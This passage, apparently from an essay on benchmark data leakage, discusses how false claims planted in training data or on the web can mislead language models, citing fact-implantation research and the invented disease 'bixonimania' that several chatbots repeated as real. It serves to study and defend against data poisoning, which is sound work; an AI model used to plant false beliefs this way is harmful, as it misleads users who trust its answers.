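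Setting up the weighting method took only about ten planted examples. But all the planted items were exact copies, so the results may not apply to reworded ones. The method also requires cooperation from whoever trains the model.

### False claims that become training data

Published false claims could also end up in training data, and models could learn falsehoods from them. OLMo learned about the government of Mars from passages mixed into its ordinary training, and researchers have implanted false facts in models with synthetic documents.

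A well-known case outside benchmarks is "bixonimania", an imaginary skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented it in 2024 and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition.

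This is weak evidence that the models learned about the disease in training. At most a few months had passed since the upload, and chatbots that search the web could have found the studies there. It does show that a few convincing documents can be enough to mislead a chatbot, whether through training or search.

A benchmark file seems less dangerous than a fake study because it usually marks its false claims as false, and a few copies among trillions of tokens probably leave little trace. The risk is greater if someone republishes the claims without their labels, or if the test includes fluent articles written to support them. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing their data in a password-protected archive rather than as plain text, which also makes test leakage less likely. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, so future models will probably learn that it was invented.
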